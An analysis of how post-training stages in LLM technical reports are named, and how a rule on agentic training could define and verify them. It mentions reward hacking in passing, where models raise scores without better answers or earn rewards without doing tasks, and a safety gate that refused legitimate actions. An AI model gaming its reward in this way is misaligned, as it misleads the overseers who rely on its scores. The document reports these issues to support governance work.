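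Five technical reports contain enough detail to compare the name of each stage with the parts of its recipe. Three are Lambert and colleagues' report on Tülu 3, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen team, 2025). The other two, *GLM-5* (Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, 2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026), cover models built largely for agentic work. The table lists ten stages that follow supervised fine-tuning, with the developers' name for each and the labels a developer could honestly give it.

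| Stage | Examples | Reward | Episode | Update rule | Labels that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, "Preference Tuning" | Stored pairs | Preference marks in the pairs | One answer | DPO | DPO, RLHF in the loose sense |
| Tülu 3, "Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards" | Fresh attempts | Checks | One answer | PPO | RLVR, partly reasoning RL |
| R1, "First RL Stage" | Fresh attempts | Checks, a measure of language mixing | One answer | GRPO | RLVR, reasoning RL |
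| R1, "Second RL Stage" | Fresh attempts | Checks, then also reward models | One answer | GRPO | RLVR, reasoning RL, RLHF |
| Qwen3, "Reasoning RL" | Recent attempts, partly reused | Checks | One answer | GRPO | RLVR, reasoning RL |
| Qwen3, "General RL" | Fresh attempts | Rules, a grader with reference answers, a reward model | One answer or several turns | Not stated | RLHF, RLVR, agentic RL |
| GLM-5, "Reasoning RL" | Fresh attempts | Checks and judge models | One answer, or reasoning with tools | GRPO variant | RLVR, reasoning RL, agentic RL under loose definitions |
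| GLM-5, "Agentic RL" | Slightly old attempts | Checks in the environment | Many turns | Variant with its own clipping | Agentic RL, RLVR |
| GLM-5, "General RL" | Fresh attempts, human-written replies as models of style | Rules and two kinds of reward model | Chat, writing, translation and similar tasks | Not stated | RLHF, partly RLVR |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, "Reinforcement Learning" | Fresh attempts | A verifier or a reward model, depending on the task | One answer or several turns | GRPO | RLVR, RLHF, reasoning RL, agentic RL |

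### Checks and preferences in one recipe

Tülu 3 is the easiest recipe to label because Lambert and colleagues applied a single method in each stage. They used 939,344 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and a pool of 354,192 preference pairs for DPO. They call some of the pairs "on-policy" because one reply came from the supervised fine-tuned model. The term could mislead an inspector, since all the pairs were collected before DPO began and the stage was therefore offline. They also call the preference data synthetic, so "human feedback" would be a poor description of it.

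The effects of the stages don't match their names either. On the MATH benchmark, the version with 8 billion weights scored 31.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 42.0% after DPO and 43.7% after RLVR, so most of the improvement came during the preference stage. For the largest version, with 405 billion weights, DPO instead lowered the score from 63.4% to 59.9%, and RLVR then raised it to 67.3%.

R1's "Second RL Stage" does combine two sources of reward. Guo and colleagues write the total as a sum:

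reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

The reasoning reward comes from rule-based checks on mathematics, coding and logic prompts. For general prompts, such as requests for creative writing, the reward comes from trained models that score helpfulness or safety. The language reward, added because earlier versions mixed English and Chinese, is the proportion of words in the model's reasoning that are in the intended language.

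The stage ran for 1,700 steps, but the general prompts and preference rewards were added only for the last 400. Guo and colleagues kept this part short because they found that longer training on a reward model could lead to reward hacking, in which the model learns to raise its score without giving better answers. Most of the steps were therefore RLVR, but the stage's effect was closer to that of RLHF. R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares replies to everyday requests, rose from 62.1 to 87.6 during the stage. The model had already been through a great deal of reasoning training, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%.

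"RLHF" is also only loosely accurate for those 400 steps, because the feedback used to train the helpfulness model came from AI. Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 compare two replies to the same request, judging each pair four times in random order, and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear enough winner. They trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe", without comparing replies.

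An inspector might also suspect agentic training where there was none. R1's training data included 8,000 bugs from GitHub, each with a description, the faulty code and failing unit tests. A summary such as "reinforcement learning on real software bugs with unit tests" would accurately describe this data, but also training in which a model opens files and runs commands. Guo and colleagues report that R1 could not use tools such as search engines, so it presumably wrote each fix in one answer. They also report doing little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing the answers took too long.

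An inspector could not identify the method from the software either, because DeepSeek's training program supports PPO, GRPO and DPO. The inspector would need the settings for each stage, and these can differ greatly from what a method's name suggests. In the First RL Stage, Guo and colleagues set GRPO's clipping threshold to 10, fifty times the typical 0.2, so a token's probability could grow elevenfold before clipping had any effect.

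### Chat preferences and tool use in one stage

Qwen3's recipe has four stages: "Long-CoT Cold Start", "Reasoning RL", "Thinking Mode Fusion" and "General RL". CoT is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The first and third stages are supervised fine-tuning. "Reasoning RL" is a clear case of RLVR. It used only 3,995 questions, each with a way to verify the answer. Over its 170 steps of GRPO, the largest model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

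"General RL" is much harder to label. It covers more than 20 tasks, which the Qwen team groups into five abilities. One is "Preference Alignment", which covers helpful and engaging replies to open-ended requests. Another is "Agent Ability", in which the model calls tools and carries out complete multi-turn exchanges with feedback from a real environment. The other three are following instructions, keeping to required formats, and specialised work such as answering from retrieved documents.

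The stage also uses three kinds of reward. Rules score tasks such as formatting. For other tasks, an earlier Qwen model compares the answer with a reference, or a reward model trained on human preferences scores it if there is no reference. A developer could correctly declare this stage as "RLHF", "RLVR" or "agentic RL", because each label fits some of the tasks. The Qwen team doesn't report how many prompts belonged to each ability.

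NVIDIA's developers used a similar mixture in the "Reinforcement Learning" stage of Nemotron 3.5 Super, where they say they "jointly apply RLVR and RLHF". Their program sends each attempt to a verifier or a reward model, depending on the task. One task is competitive programming, with 2,847 training problems and a reward of 1 or 0 based on tests. In another, a finance agent searches company filings, parses documents, collects evidence and submits an answer with sources. The stage therefore includes training on preferences, checks on single answers and practice with tools.

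Later in the same report, however, the developers call the model that came out of this stage after 120 steps the "text-RLVR" checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). Colleagues who know the project would understand the shorthand, but if the developers copied it into a training declaration, they would unintentionally leave out the preference scores and the finance agent.

### Agentic data outside the agentic stage

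GLM-5's developers named their reinforcement learning stages after the intended abilities, in the order "Reasoning RL", "Agentic RL" and "General RL". The agentic stage used more than 10,000 environments for software engineering, terminal commands and difficult searches. But the "Reasoning RL" stage contained four kinds of task in roughly equal amounts, and one was reasoning with tools, so about a quarter of that stage would count as agentic under a definition that requires only tool feedback during reasoning.

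The model had also trained on a good deal of agentic data before any reinforcement learning. During mid-training, the developers increased the share of synthetic agent trajectories as they moved to longer texts. Their supervised fine-tuning data then included coding agents, search agents and general tool use. When a trajectory contained a mistake, they kept it in the text but masked it out of the loss, so that the model learned to recover from errors without learning to make them. Loss masks can thus appear in supervised fine-tuning too, so an inspector who found one would still need to know what it covered.

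*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) shows how much agentic training can take place before the agentic RL stage. The stages of this small model's recipe seem to match the labels on a declaration form: supervised fine-tuning, two-stage RLHF, "reasoning RL with length control" and "agentic RL with action-centric rubrics". But the supervised stage has three parts, and the agentic share of the text that the model learns to reproduce rises from 5.7% in the first to 29.5% in the second and 68.9% in the third. The third part is mainly meant to build agentic ability, and a reader who looked for agentic training only under "agentic RL" would miss it. The agentic RL stage also differs from most of the agentic training described above because its rewards come from rubrics.

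An agentic stage can also be small. The "General Agent" stage in the *Rufus-Air* (2026) recipe teaches general tool use before the other agent stages. For this stage, the developers filtered 10,000 synthetic tasks down to about 2,000. The model's score rose from 34.95 to 42.75 on MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, and from 74.0 to 83.8 on simulated retail customer service. Scores on mathematics, science and instruction-following tests held steady or rose slightly. These are the developers' own before-and-after scores, and the stage builds on earlier training, so they don't show how much 2,000 tasks would teach a different model. But they suggest that a declaration based on the number of tasks could make an important stage look minor.

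Some developers name their training stages without publishing what the stages contain. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, "Multi-domain RL", "Specialist" and distillation. The developers say Multi-domain RL strengthens reasoning on science and mathematics tasks with verifiable rewards, but they treat the make-up of its data as outside the report's scope. The name "Multi-domain RL" alone would also fit Qwen3's General RL.

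### Training inherited from another model

A model can acquire an ability from a teacher that learned it by reinforcement learning. This stage is usually called distillation or supervised fine-tuning, and both names are correct.

To build R1, Guo and colleagues first trained a separate model, R1-Zero, with GRPO alone for 10,400 steps. They then had R1-Zero solve thousands of problems, kept the correct and readable solutions, and used human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite them in a more natural style. R1's first fine-tuning stage imitates these rewritten solutions. A declaration that described this stage as "supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples" would be accurate, but it would leave out the reinforcement learning that produced the examples. R1's second round of supervised fine-tuning used about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*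 (2024), combining the best outputs of the model from the first reinforcement learning stage with data that needed no reasoning.

Qwen3's developers applied the full four-stage recipe to their flagship models and made the smaller ones by distillation. A small model first learns to imitate the larger model's answers, then undergoes on-policy distillation. Distillation took about a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage recipe and gave better results. A declaration for one of the small models could therefore list "distillation" but neither reasoning RL nor agentic RL, although its teacher was trained with both.

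GLM-5's last stage, "On-Policy Cross-Stage Distillation", uses earlier versions of the model as teachers, to restore abilities that later training had weakened. The developers reuse the loss from their reasoning stage, a variant of GRPO, and replace the advantage of each token with:

log(teacher's probability of the token ÷ student's probability of the token)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is log 2, or about +0.69, and training makes the token more probable. If the teacher gives it only 0.1, the advantage is about −1.10. The program doesn't compare answers, so the developers set the group size to 1. They could still honestly write "GRPO" on a form, since the code is nearly the same, but the stage has neither a group nor a reward.

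Nemotron 3.5 Super is also hard to label because its recipe divides into branches. NVIDIA trained several specialist teachers from the 120-step checkpoint. The agentic teacher was trained only on terminal, software and search tasks in sandboxes. The reasoning teacher was trained on single questions, 90% of them in science. The alignment teacher was trained mainly with a reward model that compared its replies with those of another company's model.

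The agentic and reasoning teachers both used GRPO with 16 attempts per prompt. An attempt by the agentic teacher could last up to two hours, and each weight update drew on 1,024 attempts. An attempt by the reasoning teacher was one answer of up to 131,072 tokens, and each update drew on 4,096 attempts. The reasoning run used four times as many attempts per update, but an inspector who concluded from this that it used four times as much computing could easily be wrong.

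The developers then returned to the 120-step checkpoint and distilled the teachers into it. The first round ran for 30 steps of 512 prompts each. The agentic teacher got 35% of the prompts (about 5,400), the reasoning teacher 25%, the alignment teacher 20% and a teacher that used image tools 15%. The remaining 5% went to a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint, to limit drift. A second round, which concentrated on chat and images, produced the released model. Its weights never went through the agentic teacher's GRPO run. Declaring "SFT, RLVR, RLHF and distillation" would accurately describe how its weights changed but would omit that run, the most agentic part of the project.

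### An invented mixed run

Published reports seldom give enough figures to compare how much of each kind of training a stage contains, so this example is invented. A company trains a model in a single GRPO stage on 100,000 prompts. A preference model scores the chat replies, an answer key scores the mathematics, and unit tests score both kinds of coding task, including repository tasks in which the model makes many tool calls before it finishes.

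| Task | Prompts | Tokens the model writes per attempt | Tokens in total | Share of prompts | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40,000 | 500 | 20 million | 40% | 2.4% |
| Mathematics | 30,000 | 4,000 | 120 million | 30% | 14.6% |
| Coding in a single answer | 20,000 | 4,000 | 80 million | 20% | 9.8% |
| Repository tasks | 10,000 | 60,000 | 600 million | 10% | 73.2% |
| All | 100,000 | | 820 million | 100% | 100% |

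The totals count one attempt per prompt. With a GRPO group of 16, the run would produce about 13 billion tokens, but the shares would stay the same.

Here are four declarations of this run, all true:

- **"GRPO on 100,000 prompts."** This gives the update rule and the size. It leaves out the tasks, the rewards and the tool calls, and it would be equally true of a run on nothing but school mathematics.
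- **"RLHF on chat, with additional training in mathematics and code."** Chat is the largest group of prompts, so the order is fair. The line leaves out the tool calls, and the "additional" training accounts for almost 98% of the tokens.
- **"Reasoning training with verifiable rewards, plus some preference training."** A check scores 60% of the prompts, and all of those tasks involve reasoning. The line leaves out that in 10,000 of them an environment replied while the model was still working.
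- **"Agentic RL in software repositories, 73% of tokens."** This comes closest to describing where the computing went. It leaves out that nine prompts in ten had a single answer and that a preference model supplied the reward for 40% of prompts.

If a rule restricted agentic training, probably only the last of these would lead an official to ask further questions. But an engineer could write any of the others in good faith, depending on whether they thought of the run in terms of its code, its list of prompts or its rewards.

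The prompt share can reflect the weight of agentic training in the update better than the token share does. The usual form of GRPO, which GLM-5's developers also use, averages over the tokens of each attempt. A repository attempt of 60,000 tokens then counts about as much in the update as a chat reply of 500, so each token of the chat reply counts about 120 times as much as a token of the repository attempt. Measured by weight in the update, the agentic share of the invented run is therefore nearer 10% than 73%. If the company summed over the tokens instead of averaging, the share would move towards 73%, even with the same prompts, rewards and tools.

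Token counts also depend on whether they include text that tools return. The 60,000 covers only the tokens the model writes. Training masks tool output, such as file contents and error messages, but the chips still have to process it. If the tools return another 40,000 tokens per repository attempt, including them raises the repository share to 1,000 million out of 1,220 million tokens, or 82%.

Developers report the makeup of their training in several of these measures, which makes published recipes hard to compare. Nanbeige's developers give the agentic share of supervised training in tokens, while NVIDIA's give the agentic share of distillation in prompts. Guo and colleagues list R1's reinforcement learning prompts by subject. A little under half are general prompts for helpfulness and safety, but preference rewards were active for less than a quarter of the steps in the Second RL Stage.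 Outsiders can't tell whether "Agent Ability" took up 2% or 70% of the tokens in Qwen3's General RL.

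## Definitions a declaration rule could use, tested on hard cases

A rule that restricts agent training needs a definition that developers and inspectors would apply in the same way. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, drew six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law and from good legislative practice. A definition should not cover cases that need no regulation (over-inclusiveness) or leave out cases that do (under-inclusiveness). It should be precise, understandable to non-experts, possible to apply with the information people normally have, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. Schuett concludes that lawmakers should avoid the term "artificial intelligence" and instead name the causes of risk, such as particular technical approaches. He gives reinforcement learning as an example, but researchers now disagree about whether that term covers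 DPO.

### Eight hard cases

The following cases are invented, but most resemble published recipes.

1. *DPO on tool-use trajectories.* A model learns from stored pairs of attempts at booking a restaurant table on a website. An attempt takes about 14 turns and 5,000 tokens, and a program marks the attempt that made the right booking as better.
2. *SFT on filtered agent successes.* A model tries to repair software bugs over as many as 50 turns, writing about 30,000 tokens each time. A program keeps the attempts that pass the tests, and the model learns to imitate them.
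3. *Mathematics RL with an interpreter.* A model may run one piece of Python code before it answers. Training uses GRPO and an answer key.
4. *Single-answer code repair.* The prompt contains the faulty files, the model writes one fix, and unit tests supply the reward for GRPO.
5. *RLHF on multi-turn chat.* A model without tools exchanges ten messages with a simulated customer. A reward model trained on human preferences scores the conversation, and PPO updates the weights.
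6. *Very long reasoning without tools.* A model writes 30,000 tokens on an olympiad problem in one answer. Training uses GRPO and an answer key.
7. *An imitated environment.* A model shops on a website whose pages another model writes. An attempt takes about 8 turns and 2,000 tokens, a program checks the purchase, and training uses GRPO.
8. *The mixed run.* This is the company's GRPO run on chat, mathematics and code, in which a tenth of the prompts are repository tasks with many tool calls.

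If the rule is meant to restrict training in which a model practises acting through tools over several steps, it should cover the booking, bug-repair and shopping cases and the mixed run. It should not cover single-answer repair or long reasoning, where nothing outside the model replies before the attempt ends. The Python and chat cases are arguable. In the Python case, the model uses a tool, but only for one arithmetic calculation. In the chat case, the model has to plan ahead to negotiate with a simulated customer, but it can only write.

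### Seven definitions

A rule could restrict any of the following:

- *Algorithm name:* training with PPO, GRPO or another listed reinforcement learning algorithm.
- *Reward source:* training in which a check, and not human preferences, scores or selects the attempts.
- *Turns:* training on attempts with more than one turn.
- *Outside text:* training on attempts in which text that the model did not write enters after the prompt.
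- *State or effects:* training on attempts in which the model changes something other than the written record, and the change matters later.
- *Length:* training on attempts in which the model writes more than 10,000 tokens.
- *Purpose:* training that the developer intends to make the model better at acting through tools.

The five definitions that mention attempts cover stored attempts as well as new ones. If they covered only the attempts a model makes during the run, all five would miss the booking agent, whose pairs were complete before training began. In the table, a definition catches the mixed run if any part of the run fits it.

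| Case | Should the rule apply? | Algorithm | Reward | Turns | Outside text | State or effects | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. DPO on tool use | Yes | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| 2. SFT on agent successes | Yes | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| 3. Mathematics with Python | Arguable | Caught | Caught | Unclear | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
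| 4. Single-answer repair | No | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Unclear |
| 5. RLHF on chat | Arguable | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught | Unclear | Missed | Missed |
| 6. Long reasoning | No | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| 7. Imitated website | Yes | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Unclear | Missed | Caught |
| 8. Mixed run | Yes | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Unclear |

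Classifying training by the name of the algorithm works worst. It misclassifies four of the six clear cases, because the same update rule can be used on any kind of task. The definition is precise when a legislature adopts it, but it isn't flexible, since researchers rename variants of GRPO every few months. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which Schuett quotes, defined AI partly by a list of techniques in an annex, and a list like that needs constant updating.

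A definition based on the reward source covers all the agent training, but it also covers much of mathematics and single-answer coding. Engineers do find it natural to name their work this way. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers chose RLVR over RLHF because a program could check the responses to every prompt, so they did not need to train a reward model. They used a variant of GRPO, which other developers use with reward models. The RLVR label describes their reward accurately, but it would be just as accurate for a run full of tool calls.

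Counting turns and looking for outside text both sort the six clear cases correctly. Developers count turns differently in the Python case, a problem that looking for outside text avoids. But both definitions have a serious fault that the eight cases don't reveal. Chatbot training files typically contain whole conversations, with several messages from the user. If the model learns to reproduce every reply, text it did not write enters each example after the first prompt. Either definition would therefore cover almost every chatbot.

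A narrower wording solves this by covering only training on attempts, stored or new, in which a tool, or a model standing in for a tool, replies before the attempt ends. It includes cases 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 and excludes the two single-answer cases and the chat. It also gives a clear answer for the single-answer repair case, where the amount of software involved can mislead. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a run in which a model wrote programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier can prove that a program meets its specification. The run made about 200,000 calls to the verifier, but the verifier only scored finished answers, so the model never had a reply to work with and the wording would exclude the run.

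A definition based on state and effects is closer to what people fear about agents, such as deleting files or sending money, but it takes more judgement to apply. A model that practises on an imitation shopping website changes no real shop, although it learns the same behaviour as it would on a real site. The definition would also miss a research agent that reads a hundred web pages and changes none of them. It may work better as a second tier, so that any training with tool replies has to be declared and training with lasting effects gets closer scrutiny.

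Length works poorly as a test because reasoning models write so much. A limit of 10,000 tokens catches the olympiad problem but misses the booking agent. A limit of 20 turns would no longer catch the olympiad problem, but it would still miss the booking and shopping agents.

Classifying by purpose produces no outright errors in the table, but only because each case's purpose is given. The single-answer repair case is unclear because the developer may want a better coding assistant or may be preparing the model to become an agent, as the *Kimi-Dev* developers did. An inspector can't tell which from a weight update. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about malicious intent, which is not a technical property observable on a chip.

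### Which mistakes cost most

For a government that wants to restrict agents, the most serious mistake is to miss imitation and preference training on tool use, as the algorithm definition does. These methods are cheap and worked well in Agent Q and *Kimi-Dev*. Missing the imitated website would probably matter less at present, because Liu, Xiong and colleagues built their imitated environments to evaluate agents, not to train them.

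Leaving single-answer code repair out of the definition also has a drawback, because this training improved the first edits of the agent that *Kimi-Dev* later built. But it would be hard to write a definition that includes it without also covering all training on code.

Definitions that cover ordinary conversation would burden harmless developers the most, because there are so many chatbots. The reward definition would be the next most burdensome, since it would affect anyone who trains a model on school mathematics or on writing exactly three paragraphs. Treating a mixed run as a single unit would add a smaller burden. The company would need approval for 40,000 chat prompts because the run also includes 10,000 repository tasks.

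Even a definition that sorts recipes correctly can restrict the wrong thing. Yu used DPO to train agents on tool use, just as in the booking case, and the agents broke fewer rules. A ban on training with tool replies would ban this too. That is a reason for the definition to trigger a duty to report or seek approval, and for outright bans to cover something narrower.

### A form with fields instead of categories

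A rule could also drop the categories and ask developers to report each part of the training recipe separately. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, built something similar for regulated products such as medical devices. They describe each of 48 techniques by what it changes, its goal, the data it needs, how long the change lasts, how much of the model it affects, and the type of model. They classify RLHF, DPO and RLVR as having the same mechanism, an update of the model's parameters, but different goals and data. RLHF and DPO aim at alignment and safety and use preference pairs, while RLVR aims at reasoning and uses tasks with a checkable answer.

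Afdideh and colleagues deliberately leave loss functions and reward design out of the mechanism field. They consider a change of objective highly consequential for regulators, but expect it to appear under goal and data and in separate documents about the training. The scheme lacks a field for an agent's turns or tools. Its table also has a single row for "RLVR/GRPO", which combines a source of reward with an update rule that works with any reward. Afdideh and colleagues advise developers documenting a real system to replace the standard profile with the actual implementation, and the form below follows that advice.

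It has one column for each kind of task. The entries are for the invented mixed run, with a few details added.

| Field | Chat | Mathematics | Code in a single answer | Repository tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the attempts, and when | The current model, every batch | The current model, every batch | The current model, every batch | The current model, every batch |
| What scores them | Preference model | Answer key | Unit tests | Unit tests |
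| Tools that reply during an attempt | None | None | None | File viewer, editor, test runner |
| What an attempt can change | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | An isolated copy of the repository |
| Turns: average and limit | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 25 and 50 |
| Tokens the model writes per attempt | 500 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 60,000 |
| Tokens that tools return per attempt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Share of prompts | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
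| Share of tokens the model writes | 2.4% | 14.6% | 9.8% | 73.2% |

Two more fields describe the run as a whole:

- *Update rule:* GRPO with 16 attempts per prompt, averaged over the tokens of each attempt.
- *Starting model and earlier training:* the company's own model after supervised fine-tuning on 200,000 examples, of which 8,000 were records of another developer's model repairing bugs.

People can use this form without agreeing on what "agentic" means. An engineer who thinks of this run as "RLHF plus some maths" would fill it in the same way as one who thinks of it as "agentic RL". An official who cares about tools can look at the last column. A regulator who shares Osogami's interest in actions would look at what an attempt can change, and one who follows Cohen's argument about long-term planning would look at turns and length.

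The last field deals with inherited abilities. Without it, the 8,000 bug-repair records would be declared only as "supervised fine-tuning". When a model wrote the training examples, the form should name that model and its relation to the one in training. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) ran one pipeline twice, with the same cases, prompts and verifier, and the method differed only in whether the trained model wrote its own examples. In one run, Qwen3-14B wrote the answers with its reasoning mode on and then learned to reproduce them with the mode off, which is self-training. In the other, Phi-4-reasoning wrote the answers for a separate base model, Phi-4, which is distillation from a stronger teacher.

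The form needs its own definitions. "Turn" must have one fixed meaning, or the Python case will again produce two different answers. Developers with thousands of environments, such as GLM-5's, would have to group them by tool and possible effects, which takes some judgement.

### Whether a cut-off on a continuum is arbitrary

Someone still has to decide which entries lead to restrictions. A government might require approval for any run in which attempts with tool replies make up at least 1% of the prompts or 1% of the tokens the model writes. If the company cut its repository tasks from 10,000 to 500, the run would still need approval, because those tasks would make up about 0.55% of the prompts but 12% of the tokens.

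A critic could reply that the 1% figure is arbitrary and that the differences are all gradual. Nothing important changes between 0.9% and 1.1%, or between a model that runs one line of Python and a model that runs two, and practice does not suddenly become agentic at any point between there and a 50-turn repair. A rule that treats nearly identical cases so differently looks unfair. Schuett cites a similar complaint in law, the American vagueness doctrine, under which a law violates due process if ordinary people have to guess at its meaning and would disagree about how it applies. EU law has a similar principle of legal certainty.

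A rule can be arbitrary without being vague. A law against driving "too fast" is vague. A limit of 50 kilometres per hour is clear, though somewhat arbitrary, since driving at 51 is hardly more dangerous than driving at 49. Similarly, the vagueness doctrine is a problem for a rule that restricts "agentic training" without defining it, but much less of a problem for a rule that sets a percentage. Courts have to give yes-or-no answers, as Schuett notes, so if the legislature doesn't draw a line on the continuum, a judge will have to.

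A better version of the criticism is that a clear cut-off can still measure the wrong thing. Afdideh and colleagues report an example from Europe, where a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model may take on the duties of its provider. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original. Hacker and Holweg object that some methods alter a model's behaviour substantially with almost no computing. The same problem arises with reinforcement learning. Turning DeepSeek's V3 into R1 took about 5% of the GPU hours used to pre-train V3, so an outside company that did the same work would have stayed far below one third. The 1% threshold is open to this criticism too, because a share of computing doesn't measure how much the model learned from the tasks.

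When a case is still doubtful, a rule can presume the stricter category and let the developer show otherwise. For example, if it isn't clear whether a Python session remembers earlier code, the run would count as training with persistent state until the developer produced the interpreter's settings, which takes a few minutes. The AI Act's computing threshold for general-purpose models already works as a presumption.

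How reasonable this presumption is depends on what the stricter category involves. If it means filling in the form and answering questions, a mistaken presumption wastes an afternoon. If it means a ban, the presumption would stop harmless mathematics training because an official had doubts. In the EU, it would also conflict with the principle of proportionality, which forbids measures that go further than their aim requires.

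### What an inspector can confirm

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines verification as the ability of developers or third parties to check claims about an AI system's development, behavior and capabilities. Most proposals for verifying training start from a claim, such as the total computing used, that is simpler than those on the declaration form.

Petrie and colleagues propose chips with a tamper-proof extra processor that would write verifiable "receipts" for each piece of computing. Analysing the receipts might in principle show whether a developer had used reinforcement learning on a model, but Petrie and colleagues think that knowing this alone may not be very useful. They hope future research will establish how safety depends on particular training methods, making such checks more useful.

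Their doubt is justified, since "reinforcement learning" covers training on polite conversation as well as on 50-turn repairs. It applies less to a claim such as "no attempt contained a reply from a tool", which directly concerns what the model practised. Automatic on-chip checks work only for claims that can be stated with technical precision. For the rest, Petrie and colleagues suggest that an inspector read the detailed records in a controlled room and take nothing out.

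An inspector with ordinary access to a developer's files could already confirm a good part of the form.

| Claim on the form | Best evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Update rule | Loss function and settings for the stage | What the model practised |
| Who writes the attempts | Program that generates them, names of saved models in the logs | How the writer learned its own skills |
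| Source of the reward | Reward program, answer keys, the grader's weights | Whether the reward measures what the developer wants |
| Tools and effects | List of tools, sandbox files | How often the model used them |
| Turns, tokens and shares | Records of individual attempts | Whether the set of records is complete |

The training code is the most reliable evidence, because it has to contain the loss, the mask for returned text and the limit on turns. More general checks are less informative. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing whether a developer's code has the structure of gradient descent, with a function that computes a loss, a function that computes its gradient, and a simple rule that adds a function of the gradients to the weights. The test accommodates the optimisers that developers use with PPO, so it can confirm that a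 program trains a model in the normal way, but DPO on chat and GRPO on repositories would both pass.

Environment files determine what the model could do. In *Apodex 1.1* (2026), every attempt starts from a fixed description of its environment and gets a fresh sandbox, and the developers keep an attempt only if they can reconstruct its starting state and run its verifier again. With these files, an inspector could start the same sandbox, see which tools it offers and recompute the reward.

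Recomputing a reward confirms what the program measures, which may differ from what its author meant. For example, 71 of Yu's training attempts completed the task but seemed to break the policy, and in 26 of those the safety gate had refused a legitimate action. To find such errors, Yu recommends running the starting model's attempts through the gate before any training, and an inspector could do the same.

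Logs are the best source for turns, tokens and shares because they record what happened, not only what the settings allowed. Some developers already keep logs in enough detail for their own purposes. During the training of *Avalon-M1* (2026), the developers extracted one record per session, including every tool result, every error and the reason the session ended. Every one to three days, they checked between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions across 147 environments, mainly for technical failures and signs that the model was earning rewards without doing the task. An inspector could count the tool replies per attempt by running a short script on the same records. *FSPO* (2026), which also uses GRPO, uses digests, short codes computed from a file's contents, to fix the identity of the training data and the evaluator before any comparison begins. An inspector could use a digest to confirm that the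 reward program on file is the one the developer registered.

Replaying records adds some assurance. *LocusRL* (2026) reports replaying 120 recorded games of Connect Four, with 1,106 moves, and finding no discrepancy in the boards, legal moves or results. The replay confirms the games, and the developers treat their checks on the training itself separately. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) makes the same distinction for a log that chains every environment step and weight update together with digests. An intact chain and an exact replay show that nobody altered the record afterwards and that anyone can regenerate it, but not that the claimed training procedure produced it.

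In an early version of that paper's log, the digest included a label that had no effect on the training, so two runs with identical updates appeared to be different. A declaration form built around names could have the same problem.

### Re-running part of the training

The most direct way to check a claim about training is to repeat some of the training. Repeating all of it would take as much computing as the original run, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out. The usual proposal is therefore *proof-of-learning*. The developer saves the model's weights at intervals, together with the data used in between. The inspector picks a few intervals, repeats the updates from the saved weights and compares the result with the next saved weights.

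*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which introduced the method, found that small random differences in hardware and low-level software build up, so nobody could reproduce an entire run exactly. It therefore checks only short stretches. Control over these differences has since improved. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) repeated 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and got results identical to the last bit. This required saving much more than the weights, including the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random number generator, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the dataset.

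Even a perfect replay covers only the steps the inspector chooses. Xia and colleagues calculate that checking 10 of 200 steps at random would expose a run with 10 faulty steps about 41% of the time, so a serious audit needs larger samples. Reuel and colleagues still list proof-of-learning as an open problem.

*ReplayAudit* covers fine-tuning on a dataset that the client supplies in advance. GRPO generates its data during the run, so the inspector would have an extra stage to check. They would first confirm that the saved model wrote the saved attempts, and then that those attempts and their rewards lead to the next weights. The second check is much like replaying fine-tuning, because the attempts already exist. *OVIG* (2026), another replay method, holds every input fixed except the device. For GRPO, those inputs would include the attempts and their rewards.

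The first part is harder when an environment is involved. A test runner in a saved sandbox will usually return the same result again, but a live website may have changed overnight, so the developer would have to save its responses. Mathematics problems with a single answer don't have this difficulty.

Baker and colleagues combine re-running random parts of a workload with further checks, meant to ensure that only the declared training could have produced the record. One of the 14 checks they list is that the order of the training data is verifiably random. According to a footnote, this one check does not apply to training that generates its data iteratively, such as online reinforcement learning. If the model writes the 500th batch only after the 499th update, nobody can shuffle that batch in advance.

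The passage rules out one check, but not re-running parts of the training, reproducing the optimiser's intermediate values, comparing the declared work with the facility's total computing, or examining the code. Baker and colleagues add that it may be possible to address the gap by verifying that the way the run generates its data doesn't make the record easy to falsify. They don't claim to have solved this, and they describe their checks in general as heuristics with only limited experimental testing.

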